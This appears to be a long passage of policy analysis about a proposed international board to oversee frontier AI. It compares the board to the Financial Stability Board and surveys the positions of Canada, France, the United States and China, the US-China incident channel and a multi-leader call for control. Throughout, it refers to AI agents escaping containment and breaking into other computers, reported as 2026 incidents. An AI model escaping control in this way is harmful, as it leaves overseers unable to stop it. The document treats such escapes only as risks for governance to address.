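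Frontier AI test results may be harder to share than bank data because they can also serve as instructions for an attack. Bremmer and Suleyman described almost all AI as "dual use", meaning it has military and civilian uses, and wrote that Washington and Beijing each saw an AI lead over the other as decisive. A government that thinks this way may refuse to let foreigners see what its companies' best models can do. It may also suspect that other members are withholding their worst results.

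This objection is probably the hardest to answer, because the board cannot leave out the countries that have the most to hide. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needed the support of both the United States and China.

Rivals can sometimes agree on safe conduct without revealing what their weapons can do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. The two navies accepted rules on manoeuvring and met every year to discuss incidents, but neither had to disclose the range of its missiles. The members of an AI board could likewise share ways of containing agents during training, or tell one another when an agent escaped, without handing over their models or the results of their military tests.

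Bremmer and Suleyman also saw a common interest in keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. They suggested that the two powers might jointly limit how far open-source models could help someone make a biological weapon. They proposed handling the arms race through an arrangement separate from their stability board. Carney could likewise confine his board to accidents and civilian misuse. That would give it a better chance of attracting both powers, but it would have little oversight of models that armies and intelligence agencies use, and its members might be the last to learn if one of those models escaped.

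### Does a new institution need a disaster first?

The G20 relaunched the FSB after a financial crisis had put millions of people out of work. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a serious failure. It cites the financial crisis, Chernobyl and the WannaCry attacks of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. Governments might make rapid progress on AI only after a crisis had made it too harmful to do nothing. Nothing in 2026 was on that scale. The Hugging Face and Australian incidents alarmed officials but did little direct damage.

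A crisis also weakens the companies that oppose new rules. Fay pointed out in *Global tech could be regulated like global banks* that the creation of the FSB met resistance too, so industry opposition doesn't always block regulation. But by 2009 governments had just rescued many of the largest banks with public money, which left those banks, unlike AI companies today, in a poor position to object.

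Even a great shock does not always produce an institution quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that one scholar contrasted today's disagreement about AI risk with a unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, did not open until 1957, twelve years later. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nuclear weapons were terrible, but not on what each country should give up.

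The best reason to start before a disaster is that governments can expand an existing body much faster than they can create one. When the G20 leaders first met in November 2008, the Financial Stability Forum, which Fay and Medhora dismissed as essentially a "talk shop", already had a secretariat and established contacts. Less than five months later, the leaders agreed to turn it into the FSB. The Chernobyl treaty was quick partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and its members could negotiate there.

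For Carney this is an argument for accepting a modest board now. It could run exercises, collect incident reports and get officials used to working together, even if governments refused to give it real power until something went badly wrong. But the Financial Stability Forum did not prevent the crisis that led governments to strengthen it. Countries can survive a banking crisis, though with losses, and learn to cooperate afterwards, whereas the UN panel's gravest concern was an AI system that people could no longer stop.

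### Which parts of the FSB would carry over?

Governments could copy much of the FSB's everyday work without passing any laws. Officials could meet regularly, publish a yearly risk assessment, agree on a format for incident reports, compare how their institutes test models and write voluntary standards. They could also use peer review from the start, as long as it covered simple promises, such as naming an office that would answer a warning at night. This would take a small secretariat and some specialists on loan, which is roughly how the FSB operates.

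Other functions would need new national law in most countries, because in finance they depend on powers that regulators already have. The board could agree on a list of the most important AI companies, but only national authorities could force those companies to accept outside inspections, report near misses or delay a release. Governments would also have to protect trade secrets in law before their regulators could share a company's confidential records with foreign regulators. The European Union and California have passed some of the necessary rules. A country could go further and copy the arrangements for failing banks, so that an official could keep a collapsed AI company's models running for the hospitals and tax offices that relied on them. This would address Carney's concern about dependence, but it would not have helped in June, when the government itself ordered the restrictions.

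The pressure that investors put on countries after a bad FSB review has no close equivalent in AI. Lenders may lose money if a country supervises its banks badly, but they have much less reason to charge a government higher interest because its AI institute is weak. Insurers might eventually apply some of this pressure by charging careless AI companies higher premiums, but they would first need data on enough incidents to price the risk.

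Bank capital, the basis of the FSB's best-known rule, has no counterpart in AI either. An extra $15 billion in capital absorbs a bank's losses whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or war, so regulators do not have to predict the cause. An AI company could set money aside to compensate victims, but that would not stop an escaped agent. A network restriction might stop it, if somebody had foreseen how the agent would try to get out.

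## What did Carney and Macron say at Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon?

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Carney visited Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a group of small French islands about 20 kilometres off Newfoundland, to meet the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Carney said there that France, Canada, the United States and China were at the forefront of AI and had to join forces to ensure proper regulation and "safe and effective" AI. A technology stability board would have little influence over frontier AI without the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are based. Carney's remarks come from an AFP report that Estado de Minas published in Portuguese, *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026).

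This is the clearest sign from September that Carney wanted China involved. The discussion at Évian in June had been about standards "between the democracies", and the first reports of his call for a board named no members. But AFP did not quote him mentioning the board while he was on the islands, so he may have meant a looser form of cooperation.

### The missing original

No original of the sentence has turned up in English or French, the languages Carney speaks. Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, published a longer version in Chinese in *加拿大跻身“AI前沿四国”？* (2026). In that version, Carney told reporters that Canada and France both knew how deeply AI affected their people. He said that only four countries were at the forefront of AI, and that they needed to work together on "the right framework" for making it safe and effective.

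The word "only" is missing from AFP's version. With it, Carney was excluding every other country from the group rather than just describing four leading countries.

The Portuguese text also has "regulation" where the Chinese has "framework". Regulation suggests rules that companies must obey, whereas a framework could consist of voluntary standards. If Carney was speaking French, he may have used *encadrement*, which can mean either, and the two translators may have understood it differently. This is a guess, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat "regulation" as evidence that he wanted binding rules.

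### Macron's views on AI

Macron said little or nothing about AI at the joint appearance, as far as the published reports show. According to La Télé's *Macron et Carney défendent un rapprochement profond* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, he promised closer relations in fishing, security and energy, and thanked Carney for responding quickly to his request for energy projects. Chronicle.lu's *Macron, Carney Pledge Closer Ties in Atlantic Island Meeting* (2026), a Reuters report, adds space and climate to the list, but neither report quotes him on AI.

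Carney and Macron talked privately on the islands about regulating AI, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article based partly on conversations with leaders and their aides. Macron's government was also pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI at the time.

Macron's emphasis seems to have been different, though. Carney's appeal was about safety rules, while Macron's best-documented concern was AI infrastructure. At the UN that month, Macron called for infrastructure independent of both the United States and China, according to Sputnik, and hoped to advance cooperation on AI through the G20. Carney wanted the same independence for Canada. These aims are compatible, since a government can buy or build its own computers and still agree on safety rules with the countries it no longer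 wants to depend on.

Macron also had limited time to pursue this, because his term ends in May 2027, eight months after the meeting. The next president may have other priorities.

### The Canadian readout

The Prime Minister of Canada's official summary of the meeting, *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026), gives a more cautious account. It says both men stressed that the leading AI nations "must collaborate", and it counts Canada and France among those nations. It does not name the United States or China, or mention regulation or a new body.

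Carney was speaking for himself in public, whereas in the readout his officials were describing what he and Macron had both said in their talks. Governments writing such summaries normally avoid attributing anything to the other leader that he might dispute, so it is safe to conclude that Carney went further in public than the position his officials attributed to both men.

There is too little evidence to conclude that Macron rejected the four-country idea or that Carney had second thoughts about it. The officials may have thought it improper to say what Washington and Beijing "must" do when neither had attended the meeting being summarized. Or they may have wanted to avoid annoying Trump by putting China beside the United States, or insulting Britain and Japan. No evidence favors one of these explanations over the others.

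The readout doesn't mention a board, which is weak evidence that Macron had not endorsed one by that Sunday. Carney had called for a board at some point between 14 and 20 September, and French support would have been worth announcing. The evidence is weak because the readout covered a dozen subjects and gave AI only two sentences. AI was also missing from the topics that Carney's office had highlighted beforehand, which were aerospace, energy and critical minerals, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Rencontre Carney-Macron à Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, sous le signe de l'unité* (2026). The Canadian Press, which wrote that preview, expected an essentially symbolic meeting.

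Carney and Macron made a firmer commitment on space than on AI. They directed their space agencies, defence ministries and industries to develop and share launch systems and ground stations, but gave no instructions on AI. There, "collaborate" could mean common safety tests or, equally, joint research or business deals, especially since the next sentence promoted Canada as a "reliable partner" in emerging technologies.

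### Appealing to Washington while resisting it

The meeting was an awkward place to ask for American cooperation, because Carney and Macron had arranged it largely to show that they would stand up to Trump. He had repeatedly threatened to annex Canada, and a few weeks earlier he had posted a map with the American flag covering Canada, Greenland, Mexico and other countries, as well as Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. Canada and the United States were also in an increasingly bitter trade war.

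Neither leader mentioned Trump by name in his statement, according to La Télé, but both clearly alluded to him. Macron said that France and Canada were two great independent nations that wanted to stay that way. Carney said that history remembers those who defend their sovereignty. They also honoured the islanders who in 1941 joined Free France, the movement that fought on against Nazi Germany. The islanders joined despite opposition from President Roosevelt, who wanted to preserve the existing arrangement with the collaborationist government in Vichy.

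Carney and Macron also discussed "an alliance for the future" between Canada and the EU, according to the readout. Days before the meeting, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed making Canada the bloc's first "associate member".

Carney was therefore asking for help from a government whose power over Canada he was trying to reduce. The two aims are compatible, because Canada can resist annexation and tariffs and still want American companies to test their models properly. Its dependence on those companies gives it more reason to care how they behave. Rivals have made narrower safety agreements in worse conditions, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972.

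But the superpowers had roughly equal fleets to protect, and Canada has much less to offer Washington on AI. It has no model that American companies need, and its market is too small to give it leverage over them. Trump could also easily have seen the appeal as another demand from two governments that were criticising him. Carney had been more tactful at Évian in June, where he reportedly accepted that the United States could lead the work on standards. On the islands he described the United States as one of four leading countries, alongside China, which Washington was trying to beat.

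### Do Canada and France belong in the group?

Each of the four countries has some claim to a place, but their claims are very unequal:

| Country | Models | Researchers | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models | Attracts leading researchers from all over the world | The most of any country, by a wide margin |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are among the closest rivals | Educates more of the world's top AI researchers than any other country | Second, limited by American controls on chip exports |
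| Canada | Cohere sells models mainly to businesses and governments | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three pioneers of modern AI | A 1.2-gigawatt data centre planned in Saskatchewan |
| France | Mistral sells models and offers many for download | Strong in mathematics; the home country of Yann LeCun, another pioneer | €93 billion of investment pledged in June, mostly for AI and data centres |

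The figures for Canada and France come from Sputnik, and both refer to plans. The Canadian telecoms company Bell announced the Saskatchewan expansion six days before the meeting and put the total investment at more than C$50 billion. The site would be very big, since a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But Stargate, a single programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025, aimed for about 10 gigawatts in the United States.

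The *Global AI Innovation Index* for 2026, from a Chinese government research institute, gives a rough idea of how far the United States and China lead other countries in AI. Sputnik reported that the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, with China 20.5 points ahead of the third-placed country. No other country can have scored more than about 40, roughly half the American score. An index depends heavily on what its compilers choose to count, and a Chinese institute may want China to look strong, but others outside China describe much the same gap. The Associated Press called the United States and China the world's only two major AI powers in a report from Évian published by Newsday. Aidan Gomez urged the G7 there to aim for second place as well as first, which suggests that neither his company, Cohere, nor Mistral is close to second.

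Canada's best claim in AI is its research. Hinton, working in Toronto, and Bengio, in Montreal, helped develop the neural networks that current models depend on. Hinton later won a Nobel Prize and Bengio a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. But companies in other countries turned much of this work into products. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and his student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. In June, Carney's government was still worried about losing talent.

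It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Canada and France are among the few countries outside the United States and China with a company of their own that trains general-purpose language models and sells them abroad. This supports the readout's description of them as two "leading nations" among an unspecified number, but not the idea that only four countries are at the forefront.

Li Ruiju, an academic in Xi'an, China, told Sputnik that Carney was defining the frontier in a way that suited Canada, by basic research and influence over governance rather than computing power, money or big companies. She also thought he was flattering Macron, drawing France into an alliance of "middle powers" and telling Canadian voters that their country was competitive. Sputnik has an obvious interest in making Western leaders look vain, and Li offered no inside knowledge of Carney's thinking. Her point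 about middle powers is still plausible, because Carney had said in June that such countries should not compete for favour, as Fortune (2026) reported. Courtesy may explain the remark just as well, since he made it standing next to Macron.

France and Canada could be useful as intermediaries even if they are not technological equals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China and India had found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than Washington or Brussels, and France and China issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024. Canada has an AI safety institute and Carney's experience at the FSB. In June, the two countries announced a security of information agreement, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Governments use such agreements to exchange classified material, so this one might help France and Canada share sensitive test results with each other,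 though not with Washington or Beijing.

### Who is left out?

Britain is the most surprising omission, especially since Carney was governor of the Bank of England. It has the oldest AI safety institute, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Carney may not have counted DeepMind as British because Google owns it. That would explain leaving Britain off a list of countries that own frontier companies, but it would be a poor reason to leave it out of safety work, where its institute probably has more expertise than any French or Canadian body.

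Several other countries have at least one strong claim:

- **South Korea.** Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory that advanced AI chips need.
- **Japan.** It supplies essential materials and machines for making chips, and its AI company Sakana was represented at Évian.
- **India.** It has an enormous number of AI users and software developers, and it hosted the global AI summit in February 2026.
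- **Taiwan and the Netherlands.** Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

These countries matter to oversight as well as to industry. To find out who was assembling enough chips to train a dangerous model, a board would need information from the chipmakers and their suppliers, and France and Canada could provide little of it. A club of four without India would also repeat, on a larger scale, the Financial Stability Forum's mistake of leaving out developing countries.

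A small group can agree faster, and the G20 could later admit more countries, as it did with the forum in 2009. But AFP did not quote Carney proposing that the four should found the board or have special powers in it, so he may only have been describing who mattered most.

Adding Canada and France to the two superpowers would not by itself make agreement easier, because Canada and France were already willing to sign. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which France hosted, Canada and China signed the closing statement, which included a commitment to cooperate on governing AI, while the United States and Britain refused, according to The Logic. The statement listed broad aims and required little of its signatories.

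Seven weeks after the meeting on the islands, Canada and France signed more specific commitments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits its signatories to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that are not sensitive. The signatories also agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. This was a premise of Carney's argument in September, but he had not stated it so plainly then. The other governments on the initial list of signatories were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but the American and Chinese governments did not.

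## Where do the United States and China stand?

There is no public record of the American or Chinese government replying to Carney's proposal by early December 2026, though either may have done so privately. Trump has probably heard the idea, because he attended the meeting in Évian where, according to OpenAI, Carney compared Altman's suggested forum to the FSB. Both governments have said a good deal about international oversight of AI in general, and their likely response to a technology stability board has to be inferred from those statements.

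### American objections

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day the Canadian Press reported Carney's call, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The article does not quote him mentioning Carney or a board. António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing of AI" there less than an hour earlier, so Trump was more likely answering him.

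The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. He had made a similar argument there in September 2025, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The policy is therefore older than both the Hugging Face incident and Carney's call, and the incident did not change it.

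Trump's main stated reason was economic. He said AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, saying the people who had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years were now predicting that robots would attack. This is a poor argument because the UN report he was alluding to was about when the world might pass a warming threshold, as Borenstein pointed out, and because AI agents had already broken into other people's computers by September.

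Competition with China is a more serious reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On that view, a rule that slows American companies but not Chinese ones could harm the United States more than an AI accident would.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the argument in more detail in *AI Dialogue with China*. It wants American officials to talk to China but accept no enforceable limits, because other countries could use the time to catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also began with talks. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention.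 These are fair warnings about trusting a rival to keep an agreement. But the convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet programme is also an argument for better verification.

The State Department has offered other countries an alternative to common rules. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity and to form partnerships among free-market economies. He told them they did not need to control every layer of the technology. The timing was awkward because Anthropic's newest models were still offline on the US government's orders. Eleven days earlier, Carney had drawn the opposite lesson from the same events.

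### What Washington does at home

The Trump administration intervenes in frontier AI. Its testing body, CAISI, evaluates unreleased models from every major American developer, but only under voluntary agreements. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the administration's June directive kept two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. As the title suggests, officials had few options between doing nothing and shutting models down. A law that let them require particular safeguards, or delay a release by a month, would have given them more.

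Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. The department can prosecute crimes, but it has no laboratory for testing models. In December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order directing it to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Much of the American disagreement with Carney is therefore about who would make decisions on AI. The US government would keep all of its decision-making power if the board only compared test methods, and the United States has belonged to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) on similar terms since 2009. Giving the new board power to block a release would bring it much closer to the "centralized control" that Kratsios rejected.

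His concern about "drift" applies even to a modest board, however, because FSB standards begin as soft law and national regulators turn many of them into binding rules. Carney sees this as an attraction of the model, but an official who wants to keep international talks from turning into rules could see it as a reason not to take part.

### China's position

At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked for more international governance of AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for a global framework with broad support. He said that the UN should be the main channel, that developing countries should have a larger say, and that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

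Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, which he said would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. He is not quoted as naming any, but Chinese officials usually use the phrase for groups led by the United States. A board limited to the G7 would fit the description. A board of Carney's four leading AI countries would include China but leave out almost every developing country.

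In Washington that week, China's president, Xi Jinping, said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with Xi's.

China's position is easier to reconcile with a board than the American one, but it has required little of Beijing so far. Fu did not offer to let foreigners test Chinese models. Chinese companies also publish less than his speech might suggest. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a count by the research group Concordia, cited in a column in Jewish World Review.

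China has stronger legal powers over AI than the United States. Since 2023, it has required companies to put most public chatbots through a security assessment before launch. These assessments deal largely with what a chatbot might tell people, including forbidden political content, and much less with whether an agent might escape. Still, if Chinese and American regulators agreed to a new test through the board, the Chinese regulator could probably impose it sooner.

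### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

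The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Venezuela, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of the members named in the reports belongs to the G7, but China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia are in the G20. Carney would therefore need their support if he wanted the G20 to create his board as it created the FSB.

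WAICO seems to be more about access to AI than about preventing accidents. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the "Global South" (developing countries). The day after the signing, he promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Xinhua's reports don't mention WAICO having any power to test models, collect incident reports or penalise companies.

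By September, Fu was saying that the organisation already existed and was inviting more countries to join. It had a signed agreement and a host city, which Carney's board lacked, though these don't prove that the organisation can do anything useful.

### Why might Beijing prefer its own body?

The obvious reason is influence, since the country that hosts a new organisation and recruits its first members can do a lot to set its agenda. China has been a latecomer before, as it was still outside the Financial Stability Forum when the forum chose its standards.

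The UN suits Beijing because developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's complaint that a few rich countries control AI. China also has a veto in the Security Council. Beijing may also expect the UN to move slowly, which would let it support oversight there without having to accept much of it soon.

Chinese companies could also lose from a board that focused on dangerous abilities, because several of them let people download their models. A strict standard for downloadable models would restrict these companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which mostly run their best models on computers they control. Fu's appeal to encourage open source suggests Beijing would resist such a standard.

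China might still join. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. A close copy of the FSB would make China a founding member and let it block any standard it disliked, terms it has accepted in finance for 17 years. China would probably care more about whether Western governments had settled the rules before inviting it than about the board's name.

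### The US-China incident channel

Three days after rejecting a globalist scheme, Trump agreed with Xi on a small international arrangement for AI. The two had decided in Beijing in May to start an official AI dialogue. Their governments had last held one in May 2024, under President Biden, as Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

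The presidents agreed that officials would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, made on 25 and 26 September, which are nearly the same except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Trump uses that term as a new name for AI, but in the AI industry it usually means a future system far more capable than people, so someone could misread the American version as excluding today's models.

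On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an American cyberattack and retaliate. With a quick call, they could find out what had happened and how to stop the agent.

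But many practical details were missing a week later, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit where Trump and Xi were due to meet again. Bessent had said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They may have settled some of this in Shenzhen.

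### Can anyone check it?

A government can check parts of a warning it receives. If American officials report that an AI agent is attacking a particular kind of server, Chinese engineers can look for signs of the attack on their own machines. Checking that the other side has reported everything is much harder. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. An AI agent that escapes inside one company's network may leave no signs that other countries can detect.

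Neither government has announced inspections, record sharing or any other means of verification. The American government may not know about an incident in time to report it, because it depends a good deal on what companies notice and disclose. A channel between Washington and Beijing could not make companies notice sooner what their AI agents have done.

An incident channel can be useful without verification. Each country wants the other's warnings for its own protection and has some reason to send honest ones in return. The channel doesn't limit either country's models, so a government that withholds warnings gains less than one that cheats on an arms treaty.

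The greater danger is that one government will stop answering the other. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China suspended the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two militaries did not resume them until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

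The AI channel could have the same weakness, especially if it depends on the two presidents. Bessent said the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between the countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Staff who speak regularly about minor incidents would be more likely to keep talking during a political quarrel than staff who speak only when there is a disaster.

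### Does the channel make a board more likely?

The channel shows that Trump opposes global governance but not every international arrangement on AI. It also gives Carney a modest precedent, since incident sharing was one of the two jobs he suggested starting with in Shenzhen. If American and Chinese officials agree on what counts as a serious incident, other countries could adopt their definition.

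Agreements between two powers have grown into wider ones before, as the American and British agreement on bank capital did in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty with Britain banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, and later sponsored the global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

In those cases, however, the two governments wanted other countries to accept the same limits, while the AI channel sets none. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is more promising because it could lead to common tests. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the governments to extend the dialogue to the pace of frontier development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he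 wanted to preserve American leadership, so such talks seem unlikely soon.

The channel may also reduce the two powers' interest in a board. It deals with the danger they probably fear most from each other's AI, a misunderstanding that turns into a conflict, and they can use it without sharing secrets with 20 other governments. Godek and Elmgren's advice to keep the scope narrow favours an arrangement between two countries over one among many.

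Other countries get almost nothing from the channel. If it had existed in June, it would not have required either power to tell Australia about OpenAI's agent. Countries like Canada therefore need a board as much as before, but the channel gives the two governments that matter most to the board's success a reason to do without one. On balance, it probably makes a board that includes both of them somewhat less likely in the next few years. That could change if the channel works well and officials in both capitals start to want the same information from other countries.

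### What could a board do with both, one or neither?

| Members | Most useful work | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Common thresholds and incident reports for nearly all frontier developers | Military models, and any standard that either power vetoes |
| United States without China | Comparing tests of the most capable models before release | Chinese models, including downloadable ones |
| China without the United States | Common tests for Chinese models, many of them used in developing countries | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
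| Neither | Sharing incident reports and testing models already on the market | Unreleased American and Chinese models |

If both countries joined the board, American and Chinese companies could no longer object that a common rule bound only them, which would be a great gain even if the rule were modest. But if the board decided by consensus, either country could block a finding against one of its own companies. The board's early standards would probably cover subjects on which neither country had much to hide, such as how to contain an agent during training. Peer review could then show whether the Chinese developers that publish no test results had started publishing them, and whether Washington had given CAISI any legal powers.

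A board with the United States but without China would resemble what Altman and Gomez described after Évian. Since American companies build the most capable models, the board's members would probably first see a new danger in an American test, and would have some time to repair their software before Chinese developers built models with the same ability. But American companies could still object to losing ground to China, and Washington would have by far the most influence.

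A board that included China but not the United States would suit Carney least. It would have no power over the company behind the Hugging Face and Australian incidents, and it would do much of its work alongside WAICO, which already has 29 founding members. Britain's institute would hesitate to share sensitive results with it. Washington might well see Canada's participation as siding with China during a trade war.

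Carney could start a board without the United States or China, so neither government would have to change its position first. Members could agree to warn one another when an AI agent enters their systems. Their institutes could test Chinese downloadable models without asking permission and buy access to released American ones. Members could also set common conditions for software their governments buy. Together, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada are too large a market for most AI companies to ignore.

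Such a board would see unreleased models only if companies chose to share them. Some might, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris call in November even though the US government did not. Washington could still stop them, as its June directive to Anthropic showed.

The United States could also punish countries that imposed conditions on American companies. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Carney's government dropped the tax two days later. A board without the United States would therefore be safer starting with incident reports, which would put little burden on American companies, than with rules about what those companies may sell.

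## How did other governments and the United Nations respond?

Carney was one of 22 leaders who asked countries to consider creating an international institution for AI. Their joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came out on 21 September 2026, though a Canadian Press report published by BNN Bloomberg dated it to 22 September.

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the statement. Støre said on 16 September that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was already in close contact with other leaders about AI. Carney raised his proposed board with other leaders around the same time, so he and Støre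 may have discussed it, but no report connects their conversations.

The leaders of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain signed, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined, or that count may include Finland twice.

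### Did the statement endorse Carney's board?

The leaders asked the UN's member states to "explore creating" a new institution, which does not commit any country to building one. Their separate requests to companies and to governments and regional organisations did not concern a new institution. They did not name a technology stability board or mention the FSB.

| Subject | Joint statement | Carney and Solomon |
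|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should make it mandatory and give qualified independent evaluators enough access | The board would evaluate models, according to Solomon |
| Common standards | Governments should coordinate them, and a new institution should be able to set them | Implied by the comparison with the FSB |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Carney suggested sharing lessons, without saying who would organise it |
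| Verification | A new institution should "enable" it | Nothing in their reported remarks on the board |
| Capability thresholds | A new institution should convene states when a model crosses one | Nothing in their reported remarks on the board |
| Where to negotiate | Among UN member states | Solomon approached G7 and G20 countries |

Carney's board could do everything the leaders wanted from a new institution, but so could a UN agency or an enlarged network of AI safety institutes. Germany or Kenya could sign the statement and still prefer one of those. Carney gained only written agreement from 19 other countries that a new body was worth considering.

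Stubb went a little further than the text he had signed. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he urged UN members to create such institutions, rather than only exploring the idea.

The leaders asked for testing but did not say whether they meant to pass laws requiring it. Without such a law, companies can promise to test their models but are not obliged to. The European Union's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so von der Leyen was partly asking other countries to catch up.

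"Enable verification" is also vague. It could mean that an institution sends its own inspectors to companies, or that it gives countries a common method for checking their own companies and one another's. The FSB's peer reviews are closer to the second, but they examine whether a country has adopted a rule. Countries would probably also want to know whether a particular model had passed a particular test, and FSB reviewers don't make comparable checks on individual banks.

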